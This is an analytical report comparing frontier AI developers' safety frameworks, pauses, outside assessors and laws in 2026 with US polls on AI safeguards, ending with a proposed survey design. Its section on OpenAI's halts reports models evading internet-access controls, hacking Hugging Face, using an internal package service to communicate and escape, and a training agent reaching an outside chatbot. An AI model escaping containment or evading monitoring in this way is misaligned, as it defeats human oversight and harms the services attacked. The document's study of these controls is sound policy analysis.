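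In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone.

The new policy relies mainly on publication:

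- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what the models can do, how they could cause harm and which protections are in place. They also have to disclose any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.
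- Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic's models did not meet the conditions for a review when the policy took effect, though the company had begun trial reviews.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

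The policy itself also argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Critics answer that a promise to pause is useful only if a company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. A company that can drop the promise because its rivals are moving fast will drop it in the situation it was meant for. Every developer can also use the same argument, and if each will pause only when the others do, none has a reason to go first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in July 2026 that companies had backed away from releasing systems only with adequate safeguards and were now planning to release them even when doing so was demonstrably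 unsafe.

Both sides are predicting how rivals would respond, with little evidence to test their predictions. A company that paused alone for a long time would probably lose its position, but a short pause might not have that effect and could give governments a reason to act. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended pause than against a commitment to stop for a few weeks to fix a specific problem.

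Anthropic has since revised the policy three times. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate but is not required to, which it says was already the case under version 3.0. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors, can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in effect from 26 May 2026, changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and was still current in July.

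### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under it, the company does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

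The Critical level first applied in practice in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached it for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold changed what OpenAI did even before the rating was final. The company imposed its strictest security requirements on work involving Astra and kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met those requirements.

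### How outside experts grade the companies

The broadest outside review of developers' practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Up to 3 June, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire it sent them. It organised this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area from A to F, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

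Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. Google DeepMind ranked third. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades.

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans to prevent a permanent loss of control or human extinction. No company scored above C-, and most received a D or worse. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They also questioned whether methods for detecting bad behaviour, such as reading a model's written reasoning, could prevent it.

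The table combines the reviewers' main findings on five developers with METR's earlier observation about xAI.

| Developer | What its framework or practice includes | What the reviewers want changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | detailed framework, with a commitment to outside audits | restore the pause commitment; use measurable thresholds |
| OpenAI | broad risk assessment and strong outside testing | stop leaders overriding the safety group; assess risks before staff use a model widely |
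| Google DeepMind | now covers manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company | make clear who can halt a release; add an independent audit |
| Meta | more detail on how harm could occur, including loss of control | set up audits; use measurable thresholds |
| xAI | relies heavily on numerical test scores | link thresholds to release decisions; test for AI research ability |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally, which is the finding most relevant to public demands for a pause. Some companies made pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers said these "moving goalposts" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

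The institute also campaigns for a pause and commissions polls about one, so it is not a neutral observer. Some reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. As with polls from campaigning sponsors, the institute's interest probably had the most effect on what it chose to measure. A panel that thought extinction very unlikely might have graded existential safety more leniently or not at all.

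Averaging limits the influence of any one reviewer. On the institute's scale, where a C counts as 2 points and an F as 0, a single reviewer who changed a C to an F would lower the average of seven grades by 0.29 points, less than the distance between a C and a C-. Averaging doesn't help if most of the panel shares an outlook, so the grades are best read as the judgement of experts who take catastrophic risk seriously. The descriptive findings depend less on that outlook, and Anthropic's announcement confirms the finding about its pause commitment.

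### OpenAI's halts in 2026

The institute collected its evidence before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. During a test of hacking ability, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The models used an internal service for storing software packages both as a message board and as a route to the internet.

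Testing a finished model before release would not have prevented this, because the damage occurred during research. OpenAI stopped some of its work in response, and did so again after a smaller incident in September.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | the Hugging Face incident |
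| two weeks, announced 18 August | reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | the same incident, and signs that Astra might be rated Critical |
| 20 September to 1 October | training and evaluation of its most capable models | an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the August halt gave the company time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. When OpenAI announced the halt, it was still holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Smaller runs continued. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored.

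In September, an agent working on a search task exploited a badly configured internet address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI did not stop the job for about two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. In August the company had said that, for its highest-priority alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If this was such an alert, the company missed its target by about two hours.

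OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping jobs faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops the output if the system itself fails. The system would not have shortened the two and a half hours by much if staff spent most of that time deciding what to do.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a more important change. Developers would prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies make to show that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

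Under the accompanying rules, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. Giving each reviewer a veto is a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework, which lets leaders reject safety advice, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

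In November, OpenAI described how the parts fit together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next:

- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model safe. It trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out.
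- When staff use a model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions.
- After release, the company also has to deal with users who want to cause harm. It adds outside testing for its most capable models, and investigates accounts for signs of work on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

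The halts are good evidence that a developer will stop valuable work after something has gone wrong, even without a law requiring it. They are weaker evidence that one would do so if the danger were less obvious or the halt had to last a year. OpenAI decided what to stop, for how long and when it was safe to resume.

### Anthropic's promise to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown that a group of agents could act together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over the entire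 internet with a network of hijacked computers.

The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

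Anthropic committed only to the first of these. The other two depend on competitors and governments. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". So although the essay says companies must slow down, Anthropic did not promise in September to train any model later or more slowly than it had planned.

Other developers agreed in principle. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also said AI development needed to slow down. The obstacles were competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition to a slowdown.

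On 30 November, Anthropic made its first specific commitments on speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

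Anthropic took two voluntary steps alongside the proposal. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

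The 14-day wait will slow Anthropic by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one, then:

time lost = waiting period × (1 − 1/r)

If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set Anthropic's research back by 7 days and a 90-day wait by 45. If the improvement were only 10%, the 14-day wait would delay it by little more than a day. The wait therefore delays research most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when time to study it would be most useful.

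In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait far too small. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes for the sake of argument that AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits would then total 84 days, and the real delay would be 42 days if each model doubled the speed of research. Amodei's September essay, by contrast, had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, which seems fair.

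*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company propose that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

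Brockman's donations to the super PAC network Leading the Future are compatible with this proposal only if the national rules the network wants turn out to be strict. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already found that the public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differed from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

### Outside assessors

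Anthropic has carried out the part of the September promise that it could fulfil alone. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

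OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site, within an agreed scope, and must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

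These arrangements go well beyond the older practice of giving outside testers access to a finished model shortly before release. An assessor inside the company can check whether staff follow the safety rules during training, which is when OpenAI's models broke out in July. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had already published their own investigations of that incident.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic decides whether to act on them and could end the arrangement.

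### What binds developers

Governments have begun to turn some of these practices into obligations. As of early December 2026, the main measures were:

- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets out the voluntary measures that President Trump announced on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.
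- A federal testing framework, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It is voluntary, and the order says that it does not create a licensing system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how it works, according to The Information, a technology news outlet.
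- Export controls gave the government a way to stop a release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.
- California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as TensorFeed, a technology site, summarises. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.
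- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.
- The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or have a model withdrawn from the European market.

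The Commerce Department's action in June was the strictest of these measures, but it followed no published safety standard, so developers could not have known in advance which test their models had to pass. California's law is more predictable and less demanding. It requires developers to keep the promises in their published frameworks, but mostly lets them choose what to promise and change it later, as long as they publish the new version and explain why.

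Developers also keep their legal commitments partly separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses these laws' requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than through the Responsible Scaling Policy alone. OpenAI (2026) published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models. It also covers models used only inside the company in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. A regulator would therefore probably find it easier to enforce the commitments in the legal document than a stricter promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

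## Public demands and developer practice, item by item

The table below lists seven safeguards that pollsters have asked Americans about and what developers do about each. The companies come from the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, and the entries take account of later events. The last four columns give judgments of how far the strictest developer is from what the majority wants, one for each of the four questions about strictness. "Narrow" means the developer already does most of what the majority wants, "moderate" means it does some, and "wide" means little or nothing. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

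| Safeguard | Public | Strictest developer | Laxest developer | What is required | Who checks | Binding | What stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | AI Policy Institute: 71% for a law | OpenAI: broad tests and a safety review | Mistral: failing grade for risk assessment | narrow | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Testing by independent experts | Gallup: 72% | Anthropic: six METR staff with access like an employee's | DeepSeek: no framework for an outsider to audit | narrow | moderate | wide | wide |
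| Publication of results | Verasight: 89% | Anthropic: Risk Reports every three to six months | Mistral: D- for sharing information | narrow | moderate | moderate | – |
| Government power to block a release | Verasight: 80% | several: government experts test models by agreement | xAI: not even its own test results decide a release | wide | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Halting or slowing until safety is shown | Quinnipiac: 77% | OpenAI: two halts of two weeks or less | Mistral: no full framework, so no stated condition for a halt | moderate | wide | wide | moderate |
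| A reliable way to shut systems down | FLI: 83% | OpenAI: can stop a model's output in 35 seconds | DeepSeek: can't stop copies that others have downloaded | narrow | wide | wide | – |
| No superintelligence until control is demonstrated | AI Policy Institute: 82% | Anthropic: would stop if it concluded that AI can't be built safely | Mistral: leaders play down the risk | wide | wide | wide | wide |

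These verdicts are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower. For example, METR's access to Anthropic is rated "narrow" on what is required because it goes further than most respondents probably imagined, but someone who wanted every developer's models tested by several independent groups would call it "moderate".

### Where the gaps are narrow and where they are wide

The four narrow gaps are all in the column on what is required. The strictest developers already test their models, give outsiders access, publish reports and have a way to shut a model down. Anthropic and OpenAI would largely satisfy a voter who only wanted these things to happen. But the poll questions didn't cover how good the tests should be, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment.

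On who checks, no gap is narrow. Most voters don't want to rely on the companies' own judgement. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), from a progressive advocacy group, reports that 70% of 2,257 likely voters distrusted AI developers to give safety enough priority, while 12% trusted them. People agree much less on who should replace the companies. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 who should monitor AI safety:

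- 23% chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines
- 18% chose a coalition of AI technology leaders
- 13% chose an international board of industry experts
- 11% chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress
- 20% were not sure

In total, 42% chose a body of people from the industry, nearly twice as many as chose the agency. Some may have taken "industry experts" to mean people who understand the technology rather than people who profit from it. Still, respondents seem to want someone other than the developer to do the checking, and not necessarily the government. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI. So many of the 80% who would let the government block a risky system must doubt that it would use that power well.

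The verdicts on whether safeguards are binding need the most caution. A company can't pass a law, so its voluntary practice will always look weak in this column, and much of the gap is between what the public wants and what Congress has done. A developer can make its promises harder to break, for instance by giving an outside body a veto over releases, but none of the nine appears to have done so. The public seems to value permanence. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, respondents read that a future administration could abolish the government office that tests models by agreement with developers. After seeing an argument from each side, they supported writing the office into law by 64% to 17%.

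Public demands and developer practice differ less on stopping development than the companies' retreat from their pause commitments might suggest, because OpenAI has stopped work twice. They differ more on the burden of proof. The statement that 82% agreed with requires a company to wait until it can demonstrate control. Anthropic has said it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which lets it continue until the evidence shows a problem. When the evidence is ambiguous, as the results of Anthropic's biology tests have been, work could continue under Anthropic's rule but would have to stop under the public's.

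A stricter proposal than the one in the table still has majority support. In the FLI survey of February 2026, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, while 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. In the same survey, 76% agreed that nobody should design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, and Anthropic's 14-day wait only delays this, but helping human researchers falls short of autonomous self-improvement. The survey statement also combined four dangers, so someone who objected only to AI-controlled nuclear weapons would have agreed with it.

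When asked without an opposing argument, 83% of respondents wanted humans to be able to shut AI down promptly. The same respondents then chose between two statements. One called for human control and a dependable off-switch, and the other warned that strict control rules slow progress and block useful systems. They preferred human control by 77% to 11%, so agreement bias can explain only a small part of the 83%.

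Support for slowing down is less closely tied to catastrophic risk. In the Just Capital survey, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that companies could evaluate each release more carefully. When asked which concern they most wanted addressed during a pause, 20% of these supporters named safety, loss of control or AI causing harm, 21% named data privacy and security, and 23% named nothing specific. So about 14% of all adults (0.72 × 0.20) both supported a slowdown and named a concern close to catastrophic risk. Other supporters may share that concern but not rank it first.

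### Judging developers as a group

The table judges each safeguard by the strictest developer's practice, such as OpenAI's shutdown system or Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. No single developer does as well on every item. The Future of Life Institute's grades give a rough idea of how much worse the typical developer does. The median below is the grade of the middle company when all are ranked from best to worst. The five American-owned companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

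| Area | Best grade | Median of the five American companies | Median of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C | D |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C- | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | F |

Among the American companies, the median grade for risk assessment is also the best grade, because the three leaders tied. The narrow gap on testing therefore holds for most of them. Across all nine companies, the median is D-, and four companies failed. If the table were based on the median of the nine, the gaps on testing and independent testing would be wide. The gap on publication would be moderate, since every company shares some information and none failed in that area. The verdict on superintelligence would not change, because it is already the worst possible.

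The right group depends on the purpose. For judging the products Americans use, a few companies matter most. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that among people who had used an AI tool in the past month, 40% mainly used ChatGPT and 39% Google Gemini. Only 4% mainly used Claude, whose developer received the best overall grade, and almost nobody mainly used DeepSeek.

For judging the danger, market share is a poor guide. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards, as long as its model is capable enough. A careful company can reduce only its own share of the risk. If n developers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is:

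total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For illustration, if p were 1% for each of nine developers, the total would be 8.6%. Cutting the most careful developer's risk to zero would lower the total only to 7.7%. In reality the risks are not equal. The companies with the best grades also tend to build the most capable models, and those models may account for most of the danger of loss of control. A top-graded developer's practice would then affect much more than one ninth of the total risk.

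The public's demand for binding rules is partly about the companies that lag behind on safeguards, because a law can bind them too. Someone satisfied with everything Anthropic and OpenAI do could still want a law because of Mistral and xAI.

### Objections to the comparison

Most of the poll questions are about what the government should require, not what companies should do voluntarily. People can support a law that binds every company without expecting one company to act alone, just as they can vote for higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money. This distinction matters most for halts, where a company acting alone would lose the most, and less for testing and publication, which a company can do alone without losing much. Some questions were about companies directly. Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, and the statement on systems smarter than humans was about what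 companies should not build.

Respondents may also not know what developers already do. In Verasight's June survey, only 51% had heard of Claude. Someone who calls for safety tests may be asking for something that OpenAI has done for years, and might be content to learn this. But if they also learned that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, they might want more. Ignorance of current practice is most likely to matter where the gap is already narrow. It can't explain the gap on binding rules, because there is no federal requirement that people could have overlooked.

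Developers could object that they want stronger safeguards than their practice suggests. A company may favour binding rules for everyone but decline to follow them alone. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All of these statements were conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company promised to go first, and the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, who would judge or what would end it.

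The table may not reveal a developer's motives, because a developer whose own practice falls short can still agree with the public about the law and lobby for it. One test of whether a company means it is whether it takes the steps it could easily take alone. For example, xAI could link its test results to its release decisions without waiting for anyone. Another test is whether the company supports binding rules when legislators propose them. The institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring their policy positions into line with their stated safety commitments. They made no such recommendation to Anthropic, though they asked it to restore the promise to pause that it had dropped.

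Respondents also give up nothing by asking for a slowdown, while a developer that slows down loses money, so any comparison of this kind makes the public look stricter. The answers of people who use AI every day are a partial check, because they have more to lose than others. In the Just Capital survey, 78% of daily users supported pausing or slowing development, slightly more than among all adults, and 49% did so strongly. Daily users were also more likely than the general public to call each of five listed drawbacks a major problem, from job losses to an economic downturn, and to say that a pause would greatly increase their trust in AI. A group with many people who agree with everything would give the same answers, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that people would accept the loss.

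### Polls about real company decisions

A poll that describes something a company has done avoids some of these problems, because respondents judge an actual decision. Few such polls exist, and none appears to cover the restricted release of Claude Mythos. The AI Policy Institute described that decision as background to its June survey but did not ask voters about it.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, had Morning Consult survey 1,976 adults about the dispute on 25 February. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53% would let AI companies restrict such uses, while 29% would require them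 to give the military full access. In the same survey, 47% considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, and 29% considered it necessary for national security. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), in which people answered in their own words, also found praise for Anthropic's refusal across party lines.

By June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Verasight polled people about the dispute six days later. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 38% of Republicans trusted the government more to judge the model's safety, while 9% trusted Anthropic more. More adults overall also trusted the government than Anthropic, though most felt unable to say. In safety disputes generally, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought the government should have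 the final say.

More people sided with the company in February and with the government in June. Both times, the more popular side wanted to restrict how AI was used or released. The public may care more about having limits than about who sets them, but the evidence is thin, because the two polls asked different questions and the Pentagon dispute was about weapons and surveillance rather than the risks in the table.

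Neither poll included a question on whether Anthropic's own safeguards were strict enough. The answers show which side of an argument people preferred, which is less useful than knowing what they thought of the policy.

### Where some people were laxer than a developer

No poll appears to have found a national majority that wanted weaker safeguards against catastrophic risk than a leading developer had adopted. Some groups have come closer, such as Republicans in the ITIF survey, only 43% of whom would let companies restrict military and surveillance uses. Among Republicans who knew about the dispute, 44% thought penalising Anthropic was necessary and 39% called it overreach. The five-point gap could easily be due to chance, but Anthropic's limits were clearly stricter than many Republicans wanted.

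Some users also objected when restrictions affected their own work. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Goldman (2026) reports that the company had at first considered such models too dangerous to release but was now confident in its new guardrails. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains that if a request touched on a risky topic, an older model answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. But if Anthropic suspected distillation, the practice of training another model on Fable 5's answers, it switched models without telling the user.

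AI researchers accused Anthropic of misleading its customers and hampering open research. Fortune (2026) reports that the company changed course within days. The episode can't show what the public thinks, because the critics were specialists and part of their complaint was about secrecy. But it suggests that people may judge a safeguard differently once it blocks something they want to do.

International cooperation is another possible exception, because one developer's chief executive has gone further than many voters. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments, while a narrow majority of likely voters (55%) supported working with other countries on shared safety standards.

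Pollsters may be missing other cases because they seldom let people answer that a safeguard goes too far. When a question offers that answer, a sizeable minority chooses it. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third were unsure.

### A survey that would settle more of this

A pollster could describe a real safety framework without naming the company and ask whether it is too strict, about right or too lax. For Anthropic's framework, a short description might begin like this:

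*The company tests its new AI models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Its own staff judge the results, and outside experts review some of its reports. It may pause development if it thinks this is appropriate, but it doesn't have to. It can change the policy if it publishes the new version.*

Naming a proposal's backer in a poll question can change how many people support it. In its June survey, Verasight asked about moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, and randomly varied whether the question attributed the proposal to Senator Bernie Sanders or only to "a Senator." Support fell from 69% to 64% when the question named Sanders, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. Naming a company could have a similar effect, especially after a public fight with the president.

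The survey could work as follows:

1. Before reading anything, respondents say what they think AI companies already do about dangerous capabilities.
2. Each respondent reads one of three descriptions, chosen at random. They could cover the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which differ widely in strictness.
3. A random half judge the framework as one company's policy while its competitors carry on as before. The other half judge it as a law for all companies.
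4. Respondents rate the framework as a whole as too strict, about right or too lax, with a separate option for "don't know". They then rate what it requires, who checks, whether it binds and what would stop development.

The first step would show how much of the demand for safeguards comes from people who think companies do nothing. The third step would separate support for a law from the belief that a company should act alone.

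With three descriptions and two versions of the question, there would be six groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, each group needs roughly:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If p is one half and d is 10 percentage points, n is 392. With weights as unequal as those in the Annenberg survey, n rises to about 655, which brings the whole survey to about 3,900 people. That would be large but not unusual, since Pew Research Center interviewed more people in February 2026.

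Several results are plausible, and they would have different implications:

- If most people rated even Anthropic's framework too lax as one company's policy, they would be asking for more than any developer does now, with or without a law.
- If they rated Anthropic's about right and xAI's too lax, a law that brought every company up to the best current practice might satisfy them.
- If they rated a framework about right for one company but too lax as a law, they would be accepting the developers' argument that it is unreasonable to expect more from a company acting alone.
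- If many rated the frameworks too strict, the majorities for safety rules would look much less like a demand for stricter safeguards.

Writing fair descriptions would be the hardest part. A safety framework is many pages long, and a sentence about bioweapons or the company's right to change the policy could easily sway the answers. The pollster could ask the company and one of its critics to approve each description, as the University of Maryland had experts from both sides review its briefing. Some people also choose "about right" because it sounds moderate, so comparisons between the frameworks would be more reliable than any single percentage.

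Anthropic runs a survey of the American public and plans to repeat it regularly. It could add these questions at little cost, but the results would be more convincing if they came from a pollster with no stake in the answer.
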